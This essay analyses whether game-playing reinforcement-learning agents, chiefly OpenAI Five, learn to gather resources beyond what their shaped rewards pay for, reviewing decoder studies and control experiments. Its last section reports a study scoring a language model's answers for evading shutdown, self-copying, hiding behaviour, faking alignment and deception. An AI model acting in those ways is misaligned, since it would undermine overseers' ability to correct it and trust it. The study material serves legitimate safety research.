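Against paiN Gaming, OpenAI Five had more kills, 45 to 41, and a slight gold lead in the middle of the game. Synced reports that it did not press this advantage and kept losing towers. *The Verge* described an "unusual fixation" with Roshan. The heroes attacked him repeatedly, which sometimes earned an extra life for an important hero and sometimes left their own territory undefended. *The Register* reported that they lingered outside his lair while the rest of the map was open. Cook noted that they had killed him twice, even when it meant losing part of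 their base. *The Register*'s *Game over, machines* (2018) reports that they lost two towers while fighting him the following day against the Chinese team. *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* (gabhernandez, 2018) concluded that the system spent too much time around Roshan.

The published weights explain some of this. An Aegis has a weight of 5, which is more than two outer towers (4.5 together) but less than two second-tier towers (6 together) or one barracks (6). *The Register* does not say which towers fell in the second game. If they were outer towers, the trade increased the heroes' reward but was a poor one for winning the game. Giving up part of the base is harder to explain by the weights, since the base contains the more valuable buildings. The heroes also earned no reward for standing outside the lair.

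Roshan's randomized health in training may explain the lingering better. Early networks had learned that Roshan always killed them, so they never went near him. To correct this, the developers set his health in each training game at random between zero and full. In many of those games he was an easy target, so a visit to his lair was often worthwhile. In a real match he is always at full strength. The network received the random setting as an input and could have learned to allow for it. But Roshan had been added to the training only that summer, and a half-learned habit of checking on him would waste time in the way the reporters described.

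After the paiN match, a Reddit user in the thread that gwern started complained that the Aegis had gone to supports, when it would have been worth more to the heroes who deal most of the damage. The user proposed choosing the holder by the effect on the chance of winning. The reward was split equally among all five heroes whoever picked up the Aegis, as it was for gold late in training, so it gave no guidance on who should take it. If this one anonymous viewer is right, the network had not learned which heroes should take it.

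The Chinese team exposed another weakness by having one player gather resources throughout the game while the other four kept the opponents busy. *The Verge* reports that the system did not respond and by the end faced a hero far stronger than any of its own. Cook called this a natural style for human players, but "extreme long-term planning" for the bots. The strategy also exploited the design of the reward. Subtracting the enemy team's average penalized OpenAI Five for all the gold that the Chinese players collected, but the penalty was the same whether one hero had 10,000 gold or five had 2,000 each. The network could learn only from later fights that concentrating the gold on one hero is more dangerous, and at that stage it evidently had not.

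Filip Wolski told The Register that between the two defeats the developers lowered the rewards for intermediate results such as kills and gold, hoping that the system would focus more on winning. The August weights are therefore uncertain. Berner and colleagues mention improving the partial rewards during the project but do not list the changes, and the only earlier list, from June 2018, has no entry for the Aegis. The August network may not have trained with the published Aegis reward of 5. If the developers reduced all the intermediate rewards in proportion, an Aegis would still have been worth as many towers as before.

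OpenAI said the system needed more training and fewer bugs. OpenAI did not blame the reward or the new rule that gave the whole team one vulnerable courier, which the system had trained with for only six days. Over the next eight months, further training brought the total computation to about eight times that of the August version. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although both played on the newer edition of Dota, which favoured the later version.

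Neither Dotabuff nor Vainikka mentions any fixation on Roshan in the OG match, even though the final list still gave 5 for the Aegis, the same reward as for winning. Their silence is only weak evidence that the fixation had gone. If it had, the Aegis reward alone was not enough to keep the heroes at Roshan's lair, and inexperience is the likelier cause of their behavior in August.

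## Plans read from the network's internal state

A replay does not show whether a hero planned to attack a tower or just happened to be near one. Berner and colleagues tried to answer this question from the network's memory instead of its moves. That memory, an LSTM with 4,096 units, carried its contents from one decision to the next. If a hero was on its way to a tower, the memory might contain signs of this before the hero arrived.

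In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, three of the developers, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), trained small additional networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict later events from this memory. The decoders did not choose actions.

### Training on events that had not happened yet

To learn to predict a tower's fall, a decoder needs examples labelled with what happened later. But OpenAI's training machines received each game in slices of 34 seconds and did not wait for the rest, so the fall often lay outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues let the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice stand in for the unseen future. From there they worked backwards, one decision at a time, with the rule

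yₜ = max(γ × yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where yₜ is the label at step t, xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before the event, 0.78 half a minute earlier, 0.61 a minute earlier and 0.47 at 90 seconds.

Suppose a tower falls 80 seconds after the start of a slice. Once the decoder predicts well, the labels are:

| Slice | Source of the label | Label at the start of the slice |
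|---|---|---|
| 68 to 102 seconds | The fall itself, 12 seconds in | 0.90 |
| 34 to 68 seconds | The decoder's prediction at 68 seconds | 0.68 |
| 0 to 34 seconds | The decoder's prediction at 34 seconds | 0.51 |

For quantities that add up, such as gold, the rule sums the rewards: yₜ = γ × yₜ₊₁ + xₜ. The label for winning does not decay. In the last slice it is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and in all earlier slices it is a copy of the decoder's later prediction.

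Training the win forecast also adjusted the main network slightly, because OpenAI let a small part of the forecast's training signal through. OpenAI blocked the signals from the other predictions, so training the decoders for towers and net worth did not affect what the network stored.

### What the decoders found

| Prediction | Published result |
|---|---|
| This hero will help destroy an enemy building | Scores on self-play games; examples from the OG match |
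| The enemy will destroy a building of the hero's team | Scores on self-play games |
| The hero will reach a certain part of the map | Examples from the OG match |
| Coming rewards for kills and penalties for deaths | Examples from the OG match |
| The team will win | Curves over the first OG game |
| The hero's net worth rank within its team | None |
| Future gold | None |

Raiman and colleagues tested the predictions about buildings on 1,000 self-play games. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. Predictions about the team's own attacks were best at version 10,000 of the network. Predictions about the enemy's attacks kept improving until version 56,000, the end of training. The numbering fits the later network, Rerun, since OpenAI Five had passed version 220,000 before it played OG.

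At version 10,000, Rerun still had a horizon of 180 seconds and a team spirit of 0.3. It then became a much better player, gaining about 50 rating points, but its own attacks did not become easier to predict from its memory. Perhaps the decoders had already reached their limit, or stronger defenders made attacks harder to predict.

The main result is evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, much longer than the 2.1 seconds over which training directly adjusted the memory. But the range depends partly on the decoders. The label for a tower that is certain to fall is above one half only in the tower's last 83 seconds, so a cut-off of one half would hide any earlier plan. Raiman and colleagues chose their cut-offs on 4,000 other games and do not give the values. They also dated each prediction from the first time it was correct, which may sometimes have been early by luck.

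More seriously, they did not compare their decoders with ones that saw only the current game state. Towers in a lane fall in a fixed order, and five heroes walking towards a tower strongly suggest that it is the next target. A decoder might predict the target from such facts, which the memory would contain even if the network had no plan.

### An attack that did not happen

In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked the outer tower in the bottom lane. The decoders estimated a rising probability that each would help destroy it. These estimates fell to zero when OG's heroes arrived and chased the two away. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

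Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan. The estimates dropped even though the tower was about to fall, so they tracked the heroes' part in the attack and not just whether the tower would be destroyed. One would expect this from a decoder trained on participation, however. A spectator with no part in anyone's plan would also have lowered the estimate on seeing the defenders.

A longer sequence from the same game looks more like planning. The decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle lane 55 seconds in advance. When that attack was about to begin, they also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which followed 29 seconds later. The second prediction went beyond the current fight, although the base is usually the next target for a team that breaks through the middle lane.

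### The 95% forecast

OpenAI added the win forecast in late June 2018 to see what the network was predicting. In the first OG game, the forecast dropped at about minute 5, when OG quickly killed three heroes. At about minute 18, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane, and the forecast reached 95%. The system posted such forecasts to its opponents in the game's chat, which The Game Haus (2019) described as trash talk.

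OG held out for another 20 minutes. Jesse Vainikka told LiquidDota afterwards that his team's chances had been significantly higher than the bot's forecast. He thought the forecast was based on the bot "itself playing itself, not playing a human team".

His explanation fits the training, since every label came from self-play. Hero selection before a match also supports it. OpenAI used the forecast for the opening frames to compare all 4,900,896 possible line-ups from the pool of 17 and pick the best hero at each turn. These forecasts reflected how well the network itself played each hero. They rated Earthshaker lower than human players would, because the network had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities.

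One game cannot show whether 95% was too high. When successive versions of Rerun replayed the same game, their forecasts approached those of OpenAI Five. This shows that the estimate was stable, but not that it was accurate, because Rerun had also learned only from self-play. In August 2018 OpenAI had published forecasts of 95%, 76.2% and 2.9% for three games, each made after the heroes were chosen. The system won the first two and lost the third, but three games are too few to check the percentages.

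A player that collects gold only as a means to winning needs some estimate of its chance of winning. OpenAI Five's memory contained such an estimate, but these results do not establish that the network used it to choose actions.

### Why a forecast is not a goal

Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five developed "macro-action representations and goals", but the word "goals" goes beyond their evidence. Their decoders also predicted which of its own buildings the team would lose, and those predictions improved for longest. Being able to predict an event from the network's internal state therefore doesn't show that the network was aiming for it.

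The memory would probably have held information about coming towers whether or not the network planned to attack them, because the output that forecast reward for PPO read the same memory and could use that information.

Even a perfect demonstration of planning for towers would say little about emergent acquisition, since the shaped reward paid for towers directly.

The forecast of net worth rank is more relevant to gold, and it did affect play, because engineers had connected it to the script that decided which hero bought wards. The network's own choices seem to have depended less on which heroes were rich. The Game Haus reported that supports in the OG match did not hold back to let a core take the gold for a kill. A network may forecast each hero's wealth without using that forecast to direct gold to anyone.

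Recent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, supports this caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model uses it to make decisions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. Decoders could read the count from parts of the final layers that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing certain parts changed the answer although decoders could recover little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that in language models judging true and false statements, many features that a decoder relied on did not drive behaviour.

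To show that a network uses a plan, researchers have to change the plan inside the network and see whether its behaviour follows. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their decoders predicted where the agent would walk and push boxes from its internal state, and did far better than decoders that saw only the board. The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long way to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box, and edited the agent's memory to favour the long way.

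| Edit in the agent's last layer | Agent took the long way | With random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Walking route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route for a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The Sokoban agent therefore acted on its internal plans. Like OpenAI Five, it learned by trial and error without an explicit model of its world, so OpenAI Five may also have acted on internal plans when it attacked towers. Raiman and colleagues did not test this by editing the network's internal state.

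### Setting gold against winning

The most informative test would put predicted gold in conflict with winning, since the two mostly point the same way in ordinary play.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small model of how rewarding a means can lead an agent to neglect the real goal. The agent has to pass through a middle state, with a reward of −1, to reach a final state with a large reward M, after which it spends a long time back at the start. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for the middle state, and the wait at the start is long enough, the best policy is to stay in the middle state forever. The danger is greatest when the real goal is rarely available and the means is always available. Dota 2 has some of this structure, since a team can win only once per game but can collect gold every minute.

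A test for OpenAI Five could start from saved positions at about minute 10 of an even game. With the longest horizon and full reward sharing, ten percentage points of win probability were worth roughly 330 to 400 gold. Researchers would look for positions in which a team can collect some gold only by giving up ten points, and check the cost by playing each choice out many times. Three patterns would be telling:

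| Gold on offer for ten points of win probability | Player that follows the shaped reward | Player that follows winning | Player drawn to gold beyond its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Declines | Declines | Takes it |
| 600 | Takes it | Declines | Takes it |

The win decoder would help rule out simple misjudgement. If its predicted chance of winning fell as the heroes turned towards the gold, the network's memory contained information that the move hurt their chances, and they went anyway.

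Researchers would then edit the memory to raise the predicted gold while leaving the actual gold and, as far as possible, the win forecast unchanged. If the heroes went for the gold more often, the prediction was helping to drive the choice. The experiment would probably need new decoders, since Bush and colleagues could add a decoder's weights directly to the memory only because their decoders were linear. It would also need the network itself, because the replays and videos of the predictions that OpenAI published for the OG games are not enough to edit the memory.

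If editing the network's internal state failed to change its behaviour, that would prove little. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded a rough map and upcoming moves from a language model navigating a grid. Replacing parts of the model's internal state changed its moves only when the researchers did so in all layers at once. The model also pursued a key that had no use. When the researchers removed the only door but left its key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

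Choice tests of this kind can also trace where a preference came from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents with PPO to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. OpenAI Five's training favoured a hero's own gold much more strongly early on than later. Running the conflict test on successive versions would show whether an early preference for gold had outlasted the reward that produced it.

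Counting how often a network uses a gold-related concept would be a poor substitute for these tests, because a less common concept can matter more to winning. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts. Researchers replaced the agent's moves under one concept with random legal moves and measured its win rate against the program GnuGo. The win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, and from 100% to 51.8% for another that was active in 15%.

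Material in chess, the total value of a side's pieces, is a closer counterpart to gold. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measures how much, on average, the moves favoured by each layer of a chess network would change material, king safety and other quantities. In that network, learned move preferences can override the result of looking ahead. The same measurement in Dota 2 could show whether a late stage of the network turned heroes back towards creeps after an earlier one had favoured a game-winning attack.

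## Other game-playing agents, with and without pay for resources

OpenAI could not repeat its ten-month training run for every change to the reward. In smaller games, researchers can change the reward and retrain within days, sometimes on a single machine. How much they can learn about emergent acquisition from such an experiment depends on whether the agents were rewarded for the resource, whether anyone measured how much they took, and whether there was a comparable control run with a different reward for it.

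The table applies these questions to four games and one family of language models. μRTS is a small strategy game built for research, Honor of Kings is a Tencent phone game that closely resembles Dota 2, and Generals.io is a browser game about territory and armies.

| Agents | Did the reward pay for the resource? | Did anyone measure the amount taken? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| μRTS, 2021 | Yes | No, the researchers watched games | None without the payment |
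| μRTS, 2020 | In some runs | No, the researchers watched games | Yes, ten runs per reward |
| Honor of Kings | Yes | Yes, gold per minute | Professional players, for the gold figures |
| Generals.io, 2025 | In some runs | No, the researchers described the play | Yes |
| Generals.io, 2026 | No | No, playing strength only | Yes, four runs per reward |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | No | Yes, objects moved and locked | Agents rewarded for exploring |
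| OLMo-3 language models, 2026 | No | No, only the text of answers | The same model before reinforcement learning |

### Agents paid for gathering

In μRTS, each player's workers harvest resources from a grid and carry them back to a base, and the player spends them on more workers, barracks and combat units. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents for this game with PPO, which OpenAI Five also used. Their shaped reward gave 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 4 for each combat unit produced, 1 for each resource harvested, worker produced or valid attack, and 0.2 for each building constructed. They compare it to OpenAI Five's reward and point out that in both cases an agent can earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning outright.

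Harvesting ten resources earned as much reward as a win. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 300 steps away kept about 5% of its value, so it was worth about half as much as harvesting one resource immediately.

The researchers also kept a win-only score of 1, 0 or −1 for each game, which they did not use in training. They repeated each run four times with different random starts. The total shaped rewards usually ended close together, but the win-only scores could differ drastically, so an agent could do well on the shaped reward and still play poorly.

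A second comparison tested two versions of the agent. One gave orders to its units one at a time and received credit for each order separately. The other gave orders to the whole map at once and received the credit jointly. The whole-map version earned much more shaped reward, partly through better harvesting, but had about the same win-only score. In the games the researchers watched, it built more barracks and combat units and harvested with three workers, which they had not seen any existing program do.

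The opposite happened with the 128 parameters in OpenAI Five, where the win rate rose without an increase in the shaped reward. Harvesting was still generally useful, since the best μRTS agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 other programs. But Huang and colleagues trained every agent on the shaped reward, so their results do not show how much an agent would have harvested if rewarded only for winning.

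Honor of Kings has heroes, gold, experience and towers, and its researchers use a reward very like OpenAI Five's. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which describes a public training environment for the game, lists these basic weights among others:

| Event | Honor of Kings Arena | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Change in health | 2 | 2 |
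| Change in mana | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |

Five of the six weights are identical, including the odd-looking negative weight for kills, so one list was probably based on the other. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded games and tests for the same environment, also subtracts the enemy's reward from each hero's own and includes a term for the team's average. Agents trained this way are as hard to interpret as OpenAI Five, for the same reasons.

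*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the gold collected in one-against-one matches between a trained agent and five leading professionals, each playing a hero they specialized in. The agent collected between 853 and 970 gold a minute and its opponents between 431 and 754. Its lead over individual professionals ranged from 27% to 98%.

Accounts of OpenAI Five don't include figures like these, but they compare an agent with people rather than one reward with another. The agent also won, and a player who wins fights and drives the opponent out of the lane collects more gold. The agent's lead could therefore come from the reward for gold, from better fighting, or from both.

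### The same game without the payment

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), published a year before Gym-μRTS, included the missing control experiment in an easier setting, where agents played μRTS against a program that moved mostly at random. Some agents learned from the match result alone, and others from a shaped reward that gave 5 for winning, 1 for harvesting a resource, 1 for bringing it home and 7 for each combat unit, along with smaller rewards.

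A third group of agents combined the two using a method called action guidance, which the researchers tried in six versions. Each agent learned only from the match result, but at first it took 95% of its moves from a helper learning from the shaped reward. The helper's share then shrank, in most versions to zero.

| Training | Average result over ten runs (1 = always wins, −1 = always loses) |
|---|---|
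| Match result only | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 0.08 |
| Match result with guidance, weakest version | −0.06 |
| Match result with guidance, best version | 0.52 |

The agents trained on the match result alone learned almost nothing useful. Those with the shaped reward learned a great deal but seldom won. Some attacked early, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. In one typical game, an agent rewarded for harvesting kept harvesting when it could have won, and it still had not won after 6,000 ticks of game time. An agent from the best guided version was about to win at tick 440 by sending its workers straight at the enemy. The guided results varied widely between versions and between runs, so 0.52 is a best case, but the difference in behaviour is clear.

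The opponent was weak, so attacking early was the right choice and harvesting was mostly a waste. In another task, the true goal was to produce combat units, which cost resources. Agents rewarded for both harvesting and producing units emptied the map of resources before building an army. In one game, such an agent had three combat units at tick 1,410. A guided agent with no reward for harvesting had three at tick 890, because it harvested and produced units at the same time.

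The guided agent's harvesting is a small, fairly clear case of emergent resource acquisition, because its own reward ignored the resources and it timed the gathering to suit its goal. But it first learned to harvest from a helper agent that was rewarded for harvesting, and agents that had to discover harvesting on their own produced practically no units. When the helper stayed in control for longer, the guided agents kept its habit of harvesting everything first, so a preference created by a reward could pass to an agent that never received that reward.

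In later work on μRTS, *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (2024) reports that an agent can train with a win-only reward after it has imitated existing programs and learned from their games to predict who will win. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still describes intermediate rewards as often necessary for agents without this initial training.

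Generals.io is a harder test because skilled people play it. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. The general produces one army unit every two turns, and each ordinary cell of territory produces one every 50 turns, so 25 cells produce as much as a general. Neutral castles produce units at the same rate as a general, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units, which the castle replaces in 80 to 100 turns. As in Dota 2, fog hides most of the map.

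Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained agents for this game first on 16,320 human games and then by self-play. Self-play with a reward only for winning soon produced an agent that spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off. They then added a potential-based reward for having more land, army and castles than the opponent. The new agent built up a material advantage, took fewer risks and beat the earlier one in 71.9% of 2,000 games.

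Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so two perfect learners would have played equally well under the two rewards. The difference therefore comes from what imperfect agents learned. In μRTS, rewarding resources made the agent gather too much, whereas here the agent without that reward took less land and fewer castles than it should have. This counts against the simple expectation that an agent rewarded only for winning will seek every resource that would help it.

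A year later, more training had removed the weakness. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that started from random parameters, used no human games and was rewarded only for the result of each game. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it led the public one-against-one rankings for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

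To get learning started without rewarding the agent for resources, the researchers placed the two generals only 2–6 cells apart. As the agent improved, they increased the distance in stages to 17–28 cells. The agent learned to capture a general before it had to learn to build an economy.

This agent's reward had no term for land or castles, so any it took were emergent acquisition. It must have taken a lot of territory, because a player that stayed at home would produce 25 units in 50 turns, while an opponent with a general and 50 cells would produce 75, and the agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. This evidence is indirect because Straka and colleagues compare agents by playing strength rather than territory. They released the replays of the agent's public games, so anyone could count the land and armies.

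They also ran a control with four runs for each reward, each on one GPU. After 24 hours the shaped agents led the win-only agents by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best win-only agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones. The researchers suspect that the gap would keep narrowing with more training. If so, the shaped reward mainly saved time, as gwern thought it did for OpenAI Five.

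### Control of objects in hide-and-seek

The clearest evidence that agents can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it comes from another OpenAI paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). It put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

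At each step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither side received any reward. Both sides learned by self-play with PPO.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
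|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers bring ramps to the shelters and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
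| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The fifth stage surprised the researchers. It relied on a quirk of the simulation that let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.

OpenAI Five's control of lanes is hard to interpret because the lanes contained towers that earned reward. In hide-and-seek, agents received no reward for objects. A hider that dragged a ramp across the floor in the opening steps benefited only later, when the seekers failed to get in. The researchers also measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and counted how many they locked, and these measures changed as each new strategy appeared. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes in the opening phase than a single hider.

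The fourth stage is the closest to what Bostrom and Omohundro worry about, because the hiders had no use for the ramps and took them only because the seekers could use them. In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders took control of the seekers by pushing them into a corner while the seekers could not move and walling them in with boxes.

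For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward tracked only the boxes' positions, and far less when it tracked everything the agents could observe. Competition led agents to use objects without a reward that singled those objects out. No run rewarded agents for locking boxes, but such a control matters less because agents already locked boxes without being rewarded for it.

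The behaviour did not always appear, however. With a single hider and seeker, no walls, and fixed boxes and starting positions, only two of the six stages appeared. Runs that learned from smaller batches of games never reached the fourth stage. Even a direct reward did not always produce gathering. When the researchers rewarded hiders for eating food that reappeared in different places, the hiders built a fort around the whole food area if it was small. If the area was a quarter as wide as the playing space, they ignored the food and built a small shelter.

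The toy world also limits how far the result generalizes. Agents cannot accumulate resources across games, because each game begins with new objects and ends after 240 steps. A box helps an agent hide or reach a hiding place, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns resources that serve a very wide range of goals. The agents also did not acquire a general skill at controlling objects. They learned a new task, building a shelter around a cylinder, slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. The experiment shows that competition can teach agents to seize useful things without a reward for seizing them, but the shelter task suggests that they would not seek such things in another setting.

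### Language models

Language models face a much wider range of situations than agents in one game. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one such model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They chose it because its developers have released copies saved at many points during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, and then to give answers that people or other judges would prefer. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. None of these rewards were for gaining resources or power.

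The researchers gave 16 saved versions the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test for six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with human wishes, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

| Point in training | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Share |
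|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning did not steadily increase such answers. Of the 16 extra flagged answers at the peak, 10 had appeared before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also the least certain figure, since two judge models' judgments matched on only 55% of answers there, compared with 88% for the final model. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

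The comparison is well controlled, because the model and the prompts stayed the same as training advanced. It is much weaker as evidence about acquisition, because the test has no category for gathering resources and scores only what a model writes in reply to a prompt, with nothing for the model to take. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour. In one, an AI organizing a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues at least recorded what a language model took, though the object it kept picking up was a useless key, which hardly counts as a resource.

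Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checkable tasks give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive. A model can solve an equation without owning anything. If they are right, the decline is not evidence against Bostrom's thesis, which already makes an exception for agents with little use for resources.
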